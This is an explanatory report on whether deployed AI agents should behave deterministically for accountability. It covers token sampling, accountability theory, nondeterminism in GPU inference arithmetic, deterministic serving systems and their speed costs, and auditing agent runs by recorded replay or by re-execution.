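# Should deployed AI agents act deterministically for the sake of accountability?

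## What the question means: agents, accountability and determinism

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out with a tool such as a database query or a payment and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task ends. Agents often act differently when given the same task twice. Some engineers and regulators therefore want deployed agents, at least in sensitive work, to be deterministic, meaning that the same complete input should always give the same output. The main argument is accountability. When an agent does harm, somebody has to find out what it did and answer for it, and that looks difficult if a second run does something else. Critics reply that good records provide accountability without determinism, and that a predictable agent is easier to exploit.

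Suppose a retailer gives refunds only within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes on day 45 asking for $400 back, and the retailer's AI agent pays. A month later, an auditor notices the payment and sends the agent the same message about the same order. This time the agent refuses. The retailer now has to explain a wrong payment made by software that no longer seems to make the mistake.

Such errors are common. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on simulated customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

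### How an agent comes to act differently

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) illustrate the loop with their own example of a refund dispute. At the start of each round the agent has a state, which consists of the customer's goal, the conversation so far, any policy text and account history the program has retrieved, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world (the order database, the clock, the support queue). The program writes some or all of this state as one long text, called the context. The model produces an output from the context, and the program parses that output into an action. The outside world returns a result, which becomes part of the next state.

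The model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the choice depends on chance. Hydari and Iqbal use a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for an action in the dispute. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating to a human, 1.0 for asking the customer a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At temperature 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 and that of denying the request falls to 0.001. At temperature 2, they are 0.453 and almost 0.08. The formula would divide by zero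 at temperature 0, so software usually takes the most probable token every time at that setting.

At any higher temperature, the program chooses by a random draw. It lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and generates a number in that range. For example, the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and escalates if it is between 0.637 and 0.839. The number comes from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that produces a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so an agent that samples its tokens will repeat itself exactly if the seed, the model, the context, the software and the arithmetic all stay the same.

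Whether an agent counts as deterministic depends on what one includes in its input. The auditor repeated the customer's message and the order number, but the clock now showed day 75, the seed was probably different, the provider may have updated the model, and someone may have edited the policy text. If all of these count as input, the auditor never ran the same case twice.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same output every time. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) notes that providers describe their seeds as "best effort" and temperature zero as not "fully deterministic". One cause is that rounding errors can vary with the other requests the server is handling. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever they could and still saw outcomes change from run to run. They could not adjust the temperature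 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

A different token may only change a phrase in a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it may lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result and changes every later choice. If an agent makes ten decisions and has a 95% chance of making its usual choice at each, it follows its usual path to the end only about 60% of the time.

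### What accountability involves

The most useful definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge what it hears, and the actor may face consequences.

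An explanation requires some agreement on the facts. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge book on accountability quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who writes that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" before anyone applies a standard or a sanction. In the refund case, that leaves four tasks. An investigator establishes which messages, records and tool calls led to the payment. Someone explains it, perhaps by showing that the policy text never reached the model, that the model misread a date, or that random sampling produced an unlikely output. The retailer has to justify letting software pay out $400 without approval. A forum then judges the conduct, and consequences may follow, such as a repayment, a fine or the withdrawal of the agent.

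The actor here is the retailer, or a manager at the retailer. Bovens means people and organisations, and nobody can usefully fine or dismiss a piece of software. Bovens's definition also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if none are imposed, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. Transparency alone is not enough for a similar reason. A retailer could publish every log its agent produced and remain unaccountable if no particular forum had the job of scrutinising them. Determinism might well help an investigator establish and explain the payment, but it has little bearing on whether anybody questions the retailer or imposes consequences on it.

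### Four properties under one word

People call an agent "deterministic" when they mean any of four things, and an agent can have each without the others.

In the strict sense, an agent is deterministic if rerunning it on the same input gives the same output. Suppose a refund agent uses a fixed scrambling rule to turn each customer's message into a number, and pays if the number is even. It always gives the same answer to the same message. But adding a comma may change the answer, and nobody can predict the answer without running the rule. The agent also pays about half of all late claims.

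Even in this sense, one has to specify which output is meant. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports repeated trials on 50 compliance cases. Anthropic's Sonnet model made the same decision every time in 41 cases, but called its tools in the same order in only 22. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, kept the same tool order in 46 cases and the same decision in 43. An auditor who checks only decisions would therefore miss changes in Sonnet's procedure, and one who checks only tool order would miss some of GPT-OSS's changed decisions.

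Another property is stability, which means that small changes to the input do not change the output. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed a good deal in how well they handled rewording, although most handled technical faults, such as a tool timing out, well. An agent would have stability alone if it drew lots each morning to decide whether to pay or refuse every claim that day. Rewording a claim would not change the answer, but the same claim could get a different answer the next day, no one could predict which, and the agent would be right only by luck.

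Then there is predictability, which is a matter of how well someone can foresee what the agent will do. Say an agent pays late claims at random, 5% of those phrased as statements and 15% of those phrased as questions. With 10,000 late claims a month, half of each kind, its owner can forecast about 1,000 wrong payments and will rarely be out by more than 60. Yet any single claim can go either way on a rerun, rephrasing it can triple the chance of payment, and every payment is a mistake. (Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence tells its users when it is likely to fail.)

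The last property is correctness, which an agent can have without being predictable. Suppose the retailer's rules for faulty goods allow a refund, a repair or a replacement, and the agent's choice varies between runs and with the customer's wording. Staff cannot predict which remedy a customer will get, but all three comply with the rules.

Confusing correctness with getting the same result on a rerun probably does the most damage. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum. Some deployers want repeatability anyway. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that regulated fields such as credit risk and clinical decision support need a predictable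 procedure "independent of whether its final answer happens to be correct". In the refund case, a deterministic agent that wrongly pays the day-45 claim would pay it again whenever it received the same complete input. The auditor could reproduce and study the error, but the retailer would lose money every time, whereas a variable agent might sometimes refuse the claim.

### The argument for determinism

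With the terms fixed, the argument runs like this:

1. Holding someone accountable for an agent's act requires establishing what the agent did and why.
2. Establishing that requires reproducing the act.
3. Reproducing the act requires a deterministic agent.
4. Determinism is achievable in deployment.
5. Determinism costs less than it gains.

Therefore deployed agents should act deterministically.

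Different authors defend different parts of this argument, and Premise 1 has the widest support. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) hold that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable, meaning that someone can reconstruct its behaviour from trustworthy evidence. They divide auditability into five dimensions: whether an auditor can recover the agent's actions, check them against policy, and attribute responsibility for them, and whether the evidence is intact and covers the agent's whole life cycle. None of the five appears to require a second run to match the first.

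*ContextNest* (2026), which concerns the software that selects documents for an agent to read, argues that audits, incident investigations and disputes all require a bit-for-bit reconstruction of the knowledge behind an agent's action, and that this is possible only if the selection is deterministic. In a test with 50 queries, each repeated 20 times over 1,060 documents, a common type of search by similarity of meaning returned varying results for 80% of the queries. But if the retailer had saved a copy of the documents its agent read before paying, an investigator could see exactly what they were, even if repeating the search returned different ones.

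The argument depends heavily on what "reproducing" means. In re-execution, the investigator runs the live model again on the recorded inputs. In recorded replay, the investigator rebuilds the past run from stored model and tool responses, without calling the model. If recorded replay is enough, premise 3 is false, because even a highly random agent's run can be replayed from its record. If re-execution is required, premise 3 is much more plausible, but premise 2 then has to explain why an investigator with a complete record also needs to run the agent again. The most likely explanation is in the words "and why", since a record of the payment may not reveal its cause, while rerunning the agent with one input changed at a time might.

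*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) calls model inference "nearly deterministic", citing experiments in which regenerated text matched the original in more than 98% of tokens, and another system that reached 100% on fixed hardware. The remaining mismatches matter because a single different token can turn a refusal into a payment. The paper also proposes that operators commit to a level of reproducibility, and it sets the required character match for agents that write prose at 0.10. Outputs from different providers' models match at 0.114 on average, so an operator could switch to another provider's model and still meet the requirement.

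*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system that scores five possible actions for a student, such as a call from a tutor or a reduced workload, and picks the one with the highest score. Identical inputs always yield the same action, and the paper claims that this provides a complete, reproducible audit trail, which sampling from a language model cannot. The claim holds for a trail that can be regenerated by rerunning the system. A log of a sampled decision is also an audit trail, and whether it is a worse one depends on whether accountability requires being able to reproduce the decision.

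### Yes, no, and only in part

Medicines regulators give the clearest "yes", but only for critical work. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) opened a consultation on rules for AI in medicine manufacturing. Under the draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22* (2025), models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity must give identical outputs for identical inputs, and manufacturers should not use language models for this work. The draft gives no reason for the rule. The rule is also unusual. According to *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, other regulations and guidance call for recorded results that someone can check, but not for byte-for-byte reproducibility.

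The rule may not last. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reported that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that the text was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in the summer of 2026 after responses suggested support for allowing generative AI. Publication is expected in early 2027, according to minutes from EMA (2026).

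In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making determinism the default. They say that a language model computes a range of possible outputs, and that forcing it to show only one hides the rare dangerous ones from testers and lets an attacker repeat any successful exploit. They would rather have stable probabilities and stable meaning than identical text. Much of their evidence concerns how to test models, however, and a developer could test with thousands of random draws and still deploy a deterministic agent. They grant that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging and certain scientific audits.

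Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, answers "no" by comparing AI with human workers in drug manufacturing. Workers vary from day to day, and the industry has never asked them to become deterministic. It trains them, monitors them and makes a named person accountable for each decision that matters. Drapeau acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a language model's explanation of its own reasoning is more output and may not describe the computation behind the answer. The manufacturer may also have no control over when the vendor changes the model.

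Most of the remaining authors want determinism in some part of the system or for some purpose. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for testing before release and for analysis after an incident, but add that this does not require agents to be deterministic in service. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* constrains the procedure around the model. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) focuses on the websites and interfaces the agent works with, whose constant changes would disrupt even a perfectly repeatable model. For the retailer, partial determinism might mean leaving the conversation to the model and using ordinary code to compare the two dates and block the payment if the 30-day limit has passed.

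## Why the same prompt can produce different answers

Premise 4 is that determinism is achievable in deployment. Running a language model means multiplying and adding its fixed numbers with others that represent the context. Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different answers, usually because of rounding in this arithmetic combined with the way servers handle many requests at once. Since 2025 engineers have found several ways to prevent this variation, but most of them slow the server down, and nearly all work only while the hardware and software stay the same.

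### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent that sets the position of the point. Language models commonly run in a format called BF16, which is compact but coarse. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078, and the processor rounds any result that falls between them.

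Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. That is slightly more than halfway from 1 to the next BF16 number, 1.0078, so the processor rounds it up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

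Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c), as it does in ordinary arithmetic. Longer sums give this more chances to affect the result. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He took eight numbers that add up to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all close to zero.

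Storing more digits helps. FP32, a format with 32 bits per number, gives the same result for both orders of the sum above. But FP32 also rounds, so adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders gives different totals in both formats.

### Why the order changes

A language model computes many long sums to score the possible next tokens. For example, each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products. The GPU, the processor that runs the model, uses a separate small program, called a kernel, for each operation and divides the work among its many cores.

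How a kernel divides a sum depends on how much other work there is. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cores and a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If that row is the only work, one core adds a and b while the other adds c and d, and the kernel combines the results as (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, both cores have plenty to do, so each takes whole rows and adds from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The total for the same row may therefore differ in the last digit.

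The other rows come from other people's requests. A single request would leave most of a GPU idle, so a server processes many together in a batch. It updates the batch after every token, as some requests finish and new ones arrive, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. When the retailer's agent decides whether to refund $400, the number of other requests on the server can affect how the GPU rounds the sums used to compute that decision.

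Traffic also affects how the server splits a single prompt. Before writing an answer, the server processes the prompt many tokens at a time (the prefill stage). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server that processes at most 8,192 tokens per step and has two 6,000-token prompts waiting. It processes all of the first and 2,192 tokens of the second, and leaves the rest for the next step. If the first prompt were shorter, the server would split the second at a later token, and the kernels might group its sums differently.

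This complicates re-execution. The model wrote some of the agent's context token by token, but when an investigator feeds the whole recorded context back to the model, the server processes all of it as a prompt. The sums may then come out slightly differently, even if nobody else is using the server.

### What the usual explanation misses

Thinking Machines Lab argues that many engineers' explanation for the variation is incomplete. In that explanation, a GPU's cores work at the same time and nobody controls which finishes first, so the order of additions changes at random from run to run. The lab calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis and quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example, who write that parallel operations "can yield different results based on execution order".

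Such races do occur in some programs. If 100 cores each add their result to a shared total as soon as they have it, the order of the additions depends on which cores finish first. This operation is called an atomic add, and the kernels that language models use to produce text rarely use it. He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time. He then multiplied one row alone by a matrix, and the same row as part of a batch of 2,048. The results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose terms were as large as a million, though each calculation gave the same result whenever it was repeated.

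A server that received exactly the same requests at exactly the same moments would therefore normally return the same answers. It is deterministic given everybody's requests, but one customer can get different answers to the same prompt because other customers' requests also affect the result. This is more favorable to premise 4 than a race between cores would be, because the server's software has access to the size and shape of each batch. The main remedies either control the size and shape or use kernels whose results do not depend on them.

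Repeating a calculation does not always produce the same bits. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt several times on an H100, a common data-centre GPU, with no other requests in the batch. The default routine for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, still gave varying results, and the runs produced two or three different texts. Switching that routine off made the runs identical. Controlling the batch is therefore not always enough, and an operator also has to test the particular hardware and software.

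### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most probable token is well ahead of the next. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one of the runs that Qi and colleagues compared, the score of a token at step 280 fell from 24.625 to 24.5, and a competing token overtook it. BF16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so this was the smallest possible change.

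Yuan and colleagues show a similar flip between two answers to the same question. In one run, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. With deterministic arithmetic, the model would have chosen the same word every time. That helps an auditor reproduce the choice, but it could make a near-tie look like a firm preference.

Once a token differs between two runs, it becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow, and the texts usually diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens of output each. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched to the end. After the first mismatch, hardly any of the following tokens matched.

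In the best-known experiment, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, requesting 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This first difference was harmless because both answers are true.

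Server load can change the substance of an answer as well as its wording, though much less often. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text of the answer changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. The share of correct answers stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A developer who looked only at average scores would therefore conclude that load makes no difference, even though an auditor trying to reproduce a particular decision would sometimes get a different one.

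The closest evidence for agents comes from tool calls. Qi and colleagues used 188 queries from a standard test in which a model has to choose a function and fill in its arguments. They found that changing the batch changed the call for two queries, or about 1%. If calls in real tasks are similarly sensitive, an agent that makes ten calls has roughly a 10% chance of making at least one that other people's traffic could change. However, the sample is small, and the estimate assumes the calls are independent.

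### Precision, batch size and the number of GPUs

Yuan and colleagues measured how much results vary with hardware, batch size and number format when the prompt and model stay the same. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on mathematics and programming tests at temperature zero. They used 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated this in three number formats: BF16, FP16 (also 16 bits, but with finer rounding) and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

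| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The test has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is nearly three problems, and the variation looks larger than it would on a longer test. On 500 other mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point in BF16. But the text of more than 90% of its answers diverged between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models probably fared worse because they write much longer answers, which contain more near-ties. The length of the first model's answers to the AIME problems had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

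Token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. When the researchers also tested random sampling, average scores still shifted with the configuration, usually more in BF16. Those results are harder to interpret because averages over a few random runs also vary by chance.

Running a model in FP32 makes its answers diverge less often, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, but up to 3.4% of answers still diverged, so the extra precision can't guarantee that a rerun will match.

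### Fixing the order of the sums

Guaranteeing exact repetition requires controlling the order of the additions. The most direct method is to write batch-invariant kernels, which divide each sum the same way regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of He's completions about Feynman were identical.

The slowdown in deterministic serving follows from the four-number example. Splitting a row between two cores is quick when the GPU has little else to do and wasteful when it is busy, so any fixed rule for splitting rows is slow some of the time. Horace He timed 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42.

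vLLM and its main open-source rival, SGLang, both adopted the idea. In September 2025 LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reported an average slowdown of 34%. In its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one in the deterministic mode. It recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the current documentation for the equivalent feature, still labels it a beta.

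Batch-invariant kernels also slow down requests that do not need them. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and measured 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system lets the server generate text quickly with ordinary kernels and checks the result afterwards. Every so often, it takes the last few dozen tokens of a request that needs determinism and recomputes them in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. The server releases the tokens if they match. Otherwise, it keeps those before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there. It also overwrites its stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones, because small errors in them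 could affect later tokens. More than half of requests never needed a correction. The server releases these requests' tokens only after checking them, so an agent would not act on a tool call that the server later withdrew.

Zhao and colleagues avoid special kernels for most operations by keeping the batch the same shape. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size does not change. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately and then generates answers in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy requests. This works well on a busy server, but with one real request and 255 dummies it is slower than batch-invariant kernels. Qi and colleagues' system, BlockLock, applies the same principle to smaller groups by padding every prompt in a group to a set width. With groups of four, it took about 5% to 7% longer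 than ordinary vLLM, but the operator has to keep the group size fixed.

Detent observes that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that answers vary because software switches between these kernels as the batch changes. Xin and colleagues find the few settings that control this switching and fix them in advance at the values that run fastest for the expected traffic.

| Approach | Measured speed | Where it does badly | Figures from |
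|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the ordinary delay per token | Heavily loaded servers | Xin and colleagues |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the ordinary delay per token | Traffic unlike the traffic it was tuned for | Xin and colleagues |
| LLM-42 | Within 3% of ordinary speed when one request in 11 is deterministic | Servers where every request must be deterministic | Gond and colleagues |
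| CoRun | 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Servers with few requests | Zhao and colleagues |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems. Each team tested its own system, on different models, hardware and traffic, and the software used for comparison keeps improving. Gond and colleagues found that LLM-42 beat SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight tests even when every request was deterministic. Xin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on a newer version of SGLang, whose deterministic mode had become 1.76 times as fast. In their tests with every request deterministic, LLM-42 took about four to five times as long as Detent, while SGLang's deterministic mode took less than 1.5 times as long as ordinary serving.

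Determinism seems to be getting easier to achieve, mainly because developers want repeatable arithmetic for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has generated, rather than for accountability. One program usually generates the answers and another does the training, and rounding differences between them can ruin the result. In a test by Xin and colleagues, a model's reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary software but reached 0.843 with matching arithmetic. Companies that want deterministic agents may therefore benefit from work that others are paying for.

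### What the guarantees cover

An auditor would need more than batch invariance, because the server can also vary how it splits prompts and whether it reuses stored results from earlier requests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define determinism for the whole server. For a fixed model and set-up, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random sampling must get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position both reach, regardless of what else the server is doing.

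They then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition, using two attention routines for each. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison with both routines. SGLang's mode passed every comparison with one routine, but with the other, the scores the model computed while writing an answer matched those it computed when reading the same text back in only 3 of 384 cases. An investigator who fed a recorded context back to the model would be making this same comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations of mode and routine failed some comparisons of every type.

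The failures are less serious than they sound, because a mismatch in the last bit of a score usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, and vLLM does not list Gemma 3 among the models it has tested. But a retailer that turned on a "deterministic" setting would be wrong to assume it works for every model.

Qin and colleagues built a server, also called Vosti, to meet their definition, and wrote machine-checked proofs that its scheduling, storage and kernels do so. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. In a simulation of long agent-like sessions, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either program's ordinary mode. The proofs assume that some things work correctly, including the compiler and the GPU, and they do not show that the answers are right.

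Even a proved guarantee normally applies to one deployment. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs that share the model. Detent's output can also change when the operator retunes it for different traffic. If the auditor wants to re-run the refund decision a year later, the retailer would need to have kept the model, the software version, the settings and access to the same type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to relax the GPU requirement by restricting kernels to a standard arithmetic operation that gives identical bits on different types of GPU.

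The guarantee also needs maintenance, because a single unsuitable kernel can break it. AI agents now write some GPU kernels, and developers usually check these for accuracy and speed. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 83 published AI-written kernels for which batching matters and found that the results of 19 depended on the batch.

### Why a seed is not enough

An agent can also produce repeatable output above temperature zero by sampling with a recorded seed. This works only if the probabilities stay the same.

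In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, the agent looks up the order if the random number is below 0.637 and escalates to a human if it is slightly higher. Suppose the seed produces 0.6365, so the agent looks up the order. On a rerun, a different batch changes the rounding, which lowers the probability of looking up the order from 0.637 to 0.636. The random number is still 0.6365, so the agent now escalates. A shift that small would change about one draw in a thousand, and an agent may make thousands of draws in a single task.

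The server also has to give a request the same random numbers each time it runs. If all the requests in a batch draw from one shared sequence, the numbers a request receives depend on its place in the batch. CoRun therefore keeps a separate generator for each request. SGLang computes random-looking noise directly from the seed, adds it to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows the right distribution, this selects each token with its proper probability.

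Xin and colleagues found that seeded output in SGLang's deterministic mode stayed the same when every request in the batch used ordinary random sampling. When one other request used temperature zero or a different sampling rule, the output changed in all 20 of their tests. With Detent, which accepts only requests that use ordinary random sampling, all 512 answers generated at temperature 1 repeated bit for bit in different batches.

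An agent's output can therefore be unpredictable beforehand and reproducible afterwards. But setting a seed does not ensure that the arithmetic is the same on every run. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a seed normally takes effect even when the deterministic mode is off, and the mode, not the seed, adds the batch-invariant operations. A developer could easily set a seed, see identical results on a quiet test server, and get different ones under real traffic.

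### Who can have a deterministic model

A company that runs an open model on its own GPUs can already get the same output from the same prompt every time. To do this, it has to choose a combination of model and software that passes the relevant tests, accept some loss of speed, and keep the set-up unchanged for as long as anyone might want to rerun a decision. Premise 4 is then true of the model's output, although the agent's tools and data may still return something different on a rerun.

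A company that rents a model through a provider's interface has much less control, because the provider chooses the hardware, kernels and batches. The customer can at most set a temperature, which reasoning models may not allow, and a "best effort" seed. Zhao and colleagues cite research by Atil and colleagues in which every hosted model tested gave varying output at supposedly deterministic settings. On some tasks, the gap between the best and worst scores obtainable from repeated runs was as large as 70%.

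Providers could sell deterministic service with current technology. LLM-42 already lets a customer request it for individual calls, so a retailer could pay for it on refund decisions but not on ordinary conversation. But the customer could rely on it in an investigation only if the provider also kept the old model and set-up available, which may cost more than the slower arithmetic. Until a provider offers both, a rule requiring deterministic agents would in practice push companies towards running open models themselves.

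## Reconstructing an incident by rerunning the agent or reading its record

According to premises 2 and 3, finding out what an agent did and why requires reproducing the act, which requires a deterministic agent. Both premises are too strong. A complete record can establish what the agent did, however random its choices were. Finding out why usually requires new runs of the model. Those runs don't have to match the original run, but they do require the original model, which may no longer exist.

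### The refund case, rerun and replayed

The retailer's auditor tried a loose form of re-execution by sending the live agent the same message a month later, and the agent refused to pay. By then the date had changed and the order database contained the $400 refund, so random sampling may not explain the different result. An agent that finds a refund already on an order has a good reason to refuse, whatever it would have done with the original data. The auditor should have disconnected the payment tool first, because the retailer would have lost another $400 if the agent had paid again.

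A more careful auditor would give the agent the old date and the old order record. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes this test from a live rerun, in which the tools return today's data, and notes that the agent may ask a question on the second run that it did not ask on the first. If it requests the customer's earlier claims, for example, the record contains no answer, and the auditor needs a rule for what to return, such as an error or a value from a restored copy of the database.

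In a recorded replay, the auditor's software starts with the customer's message and steps through the run, supplying the stored response wherever the agent originally called the model or a tool. Suppose the agent looked up the order and received a delivery date 45 days in the past. It then searched for the refund policy, but the search timed out and returned nothing. The model's next output was a call to the payment tool for $400.

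The auditor now knows what happened, and would know it equally well if the model had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying. But the auditor does not yet know whether the agent paid because the policy was missing.

### How closely agents repeat themselves

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Raffi Khatchadourian of IBM analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two invented financial tasks, covering 12 combinations of model and task. One task was the compliance work described earlier. In the other, data operations, the agent investigates a faulty record and decides whether to repair it, quarantine it or escalate it to a human. The table gives the share of data-operations cases in which every run agreed.

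| Model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 94% | 76% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

Each row covers 50 cases, except Opus's, which covers 25. All the models are at least a year old, and current ones may behave differently. The study requested temperature zero for Qwen, GPT-OSS and Gemini but left the two Claude models at their provider's default, so some of the Claude models' variation may come from ordinary sampling. The figures describe the agents as configured and don't show how repeatable each model could be.

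As in the compliance task, Sonnet's decisions were more consistent than its procedure. It reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Some of that variation is harmless, since two independent lookups can happen in either order. But on 44% of cases the set of tools also changed, so the agent consulted a source or attempted an action in one run but not in another.

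One case involved a trade record with a negative price. Sonnet decided to quarantine it in all three runs, but only in the first run did it also call the tool that escalates a problem to a human. If the first run had been a real incident, an auditor who reran the agent and got "quarantine" again might think the rerun had reproduced the incident, and wrongly report that the agent had never tried to alert anyone. The auditor could have avoided that mistake by reading the log of the original run.

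The percentages measure what Khatchadourian calls case unanimity, which falls as the number of runs rises, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

because they must all give the usual answer or all give the unusual one. That is 82% for two runs, 73% for three and about 43% for eight. The figure for two runs is the one that matters to an auditor who makes a single rerun and compares it with the original.

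Sonnet and GPT-OSS both score 84% on decisions, but they did not perform equally well. Sonnet was run three times per case and GPT-OSS eight, and each extra run is another chance for a disagreement. If Sonnet's cases were all equally unstable, with two possible answers each, 84% over three runs would correspond to about 63% over eight. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because some cases are so easy that they would never produce a disagreement.

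Even if an agent gives the same result in many runs, it may give a different one in the next. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a wrong payment would very likely pass eight trials in a row.

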